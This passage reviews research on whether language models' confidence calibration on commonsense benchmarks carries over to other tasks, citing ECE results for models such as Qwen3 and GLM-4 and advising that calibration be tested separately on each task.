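Good calibration on commonsense questions has carried over to similar multiple-choice questions, but nobody has shown that it carries over to tasks in general. After the supervised training on CommonsenseQA, Yaldiz and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models on OpenbookQA, which they had not trained on. Across the three model sizes, the ECE on OpenbookQA fell from between 7.2 and 19.0 points to between 4.3 and 4.8. Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.35 to their seven datasets, including CommonsenseQA, and applied it to a second group that included Social IQa. It still improved calibration, but the best temperature for the second group was 1.13.

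Transfer between more distant tasks has been less dependable. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a trivia question, and the predictions were often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable gain from transferring a confidence-prediction method between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration methods for AI agents transferred best between tasks that require similar thinking.

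In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model that learned to state its confidence using only mathematics problems also became better calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. This suggests that a model can learn calibration as a general skill, but it doesn't show whether a good score on commonsense questions predicts a good score elsewhere.

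Results from Xie and colleagues suggest that good calibration on commonsense benchmarks may not carry over to other tasks. GLM-4 was by far the best calibrated of their five models on CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, but it was the worst on the school mathematics set GSM8K, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.7 points, and the second worst on TriviaQA, with 31.5. The comparison is imperfect because confidence was measured differently on the last two sets, as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked if its answer was correct. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the commonsense results would have trusted GLM-4's confidence most, which would have been a mistake on trivia.

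Anyone relying on a model's confidence for a particular task should test how well it matches correctness on questions from that task, using the same prompt and the same method of obtaining confidence. Three hundred answers given with about 90% confidence are enough to tell whether about 90% of such answers are right or only 80%.
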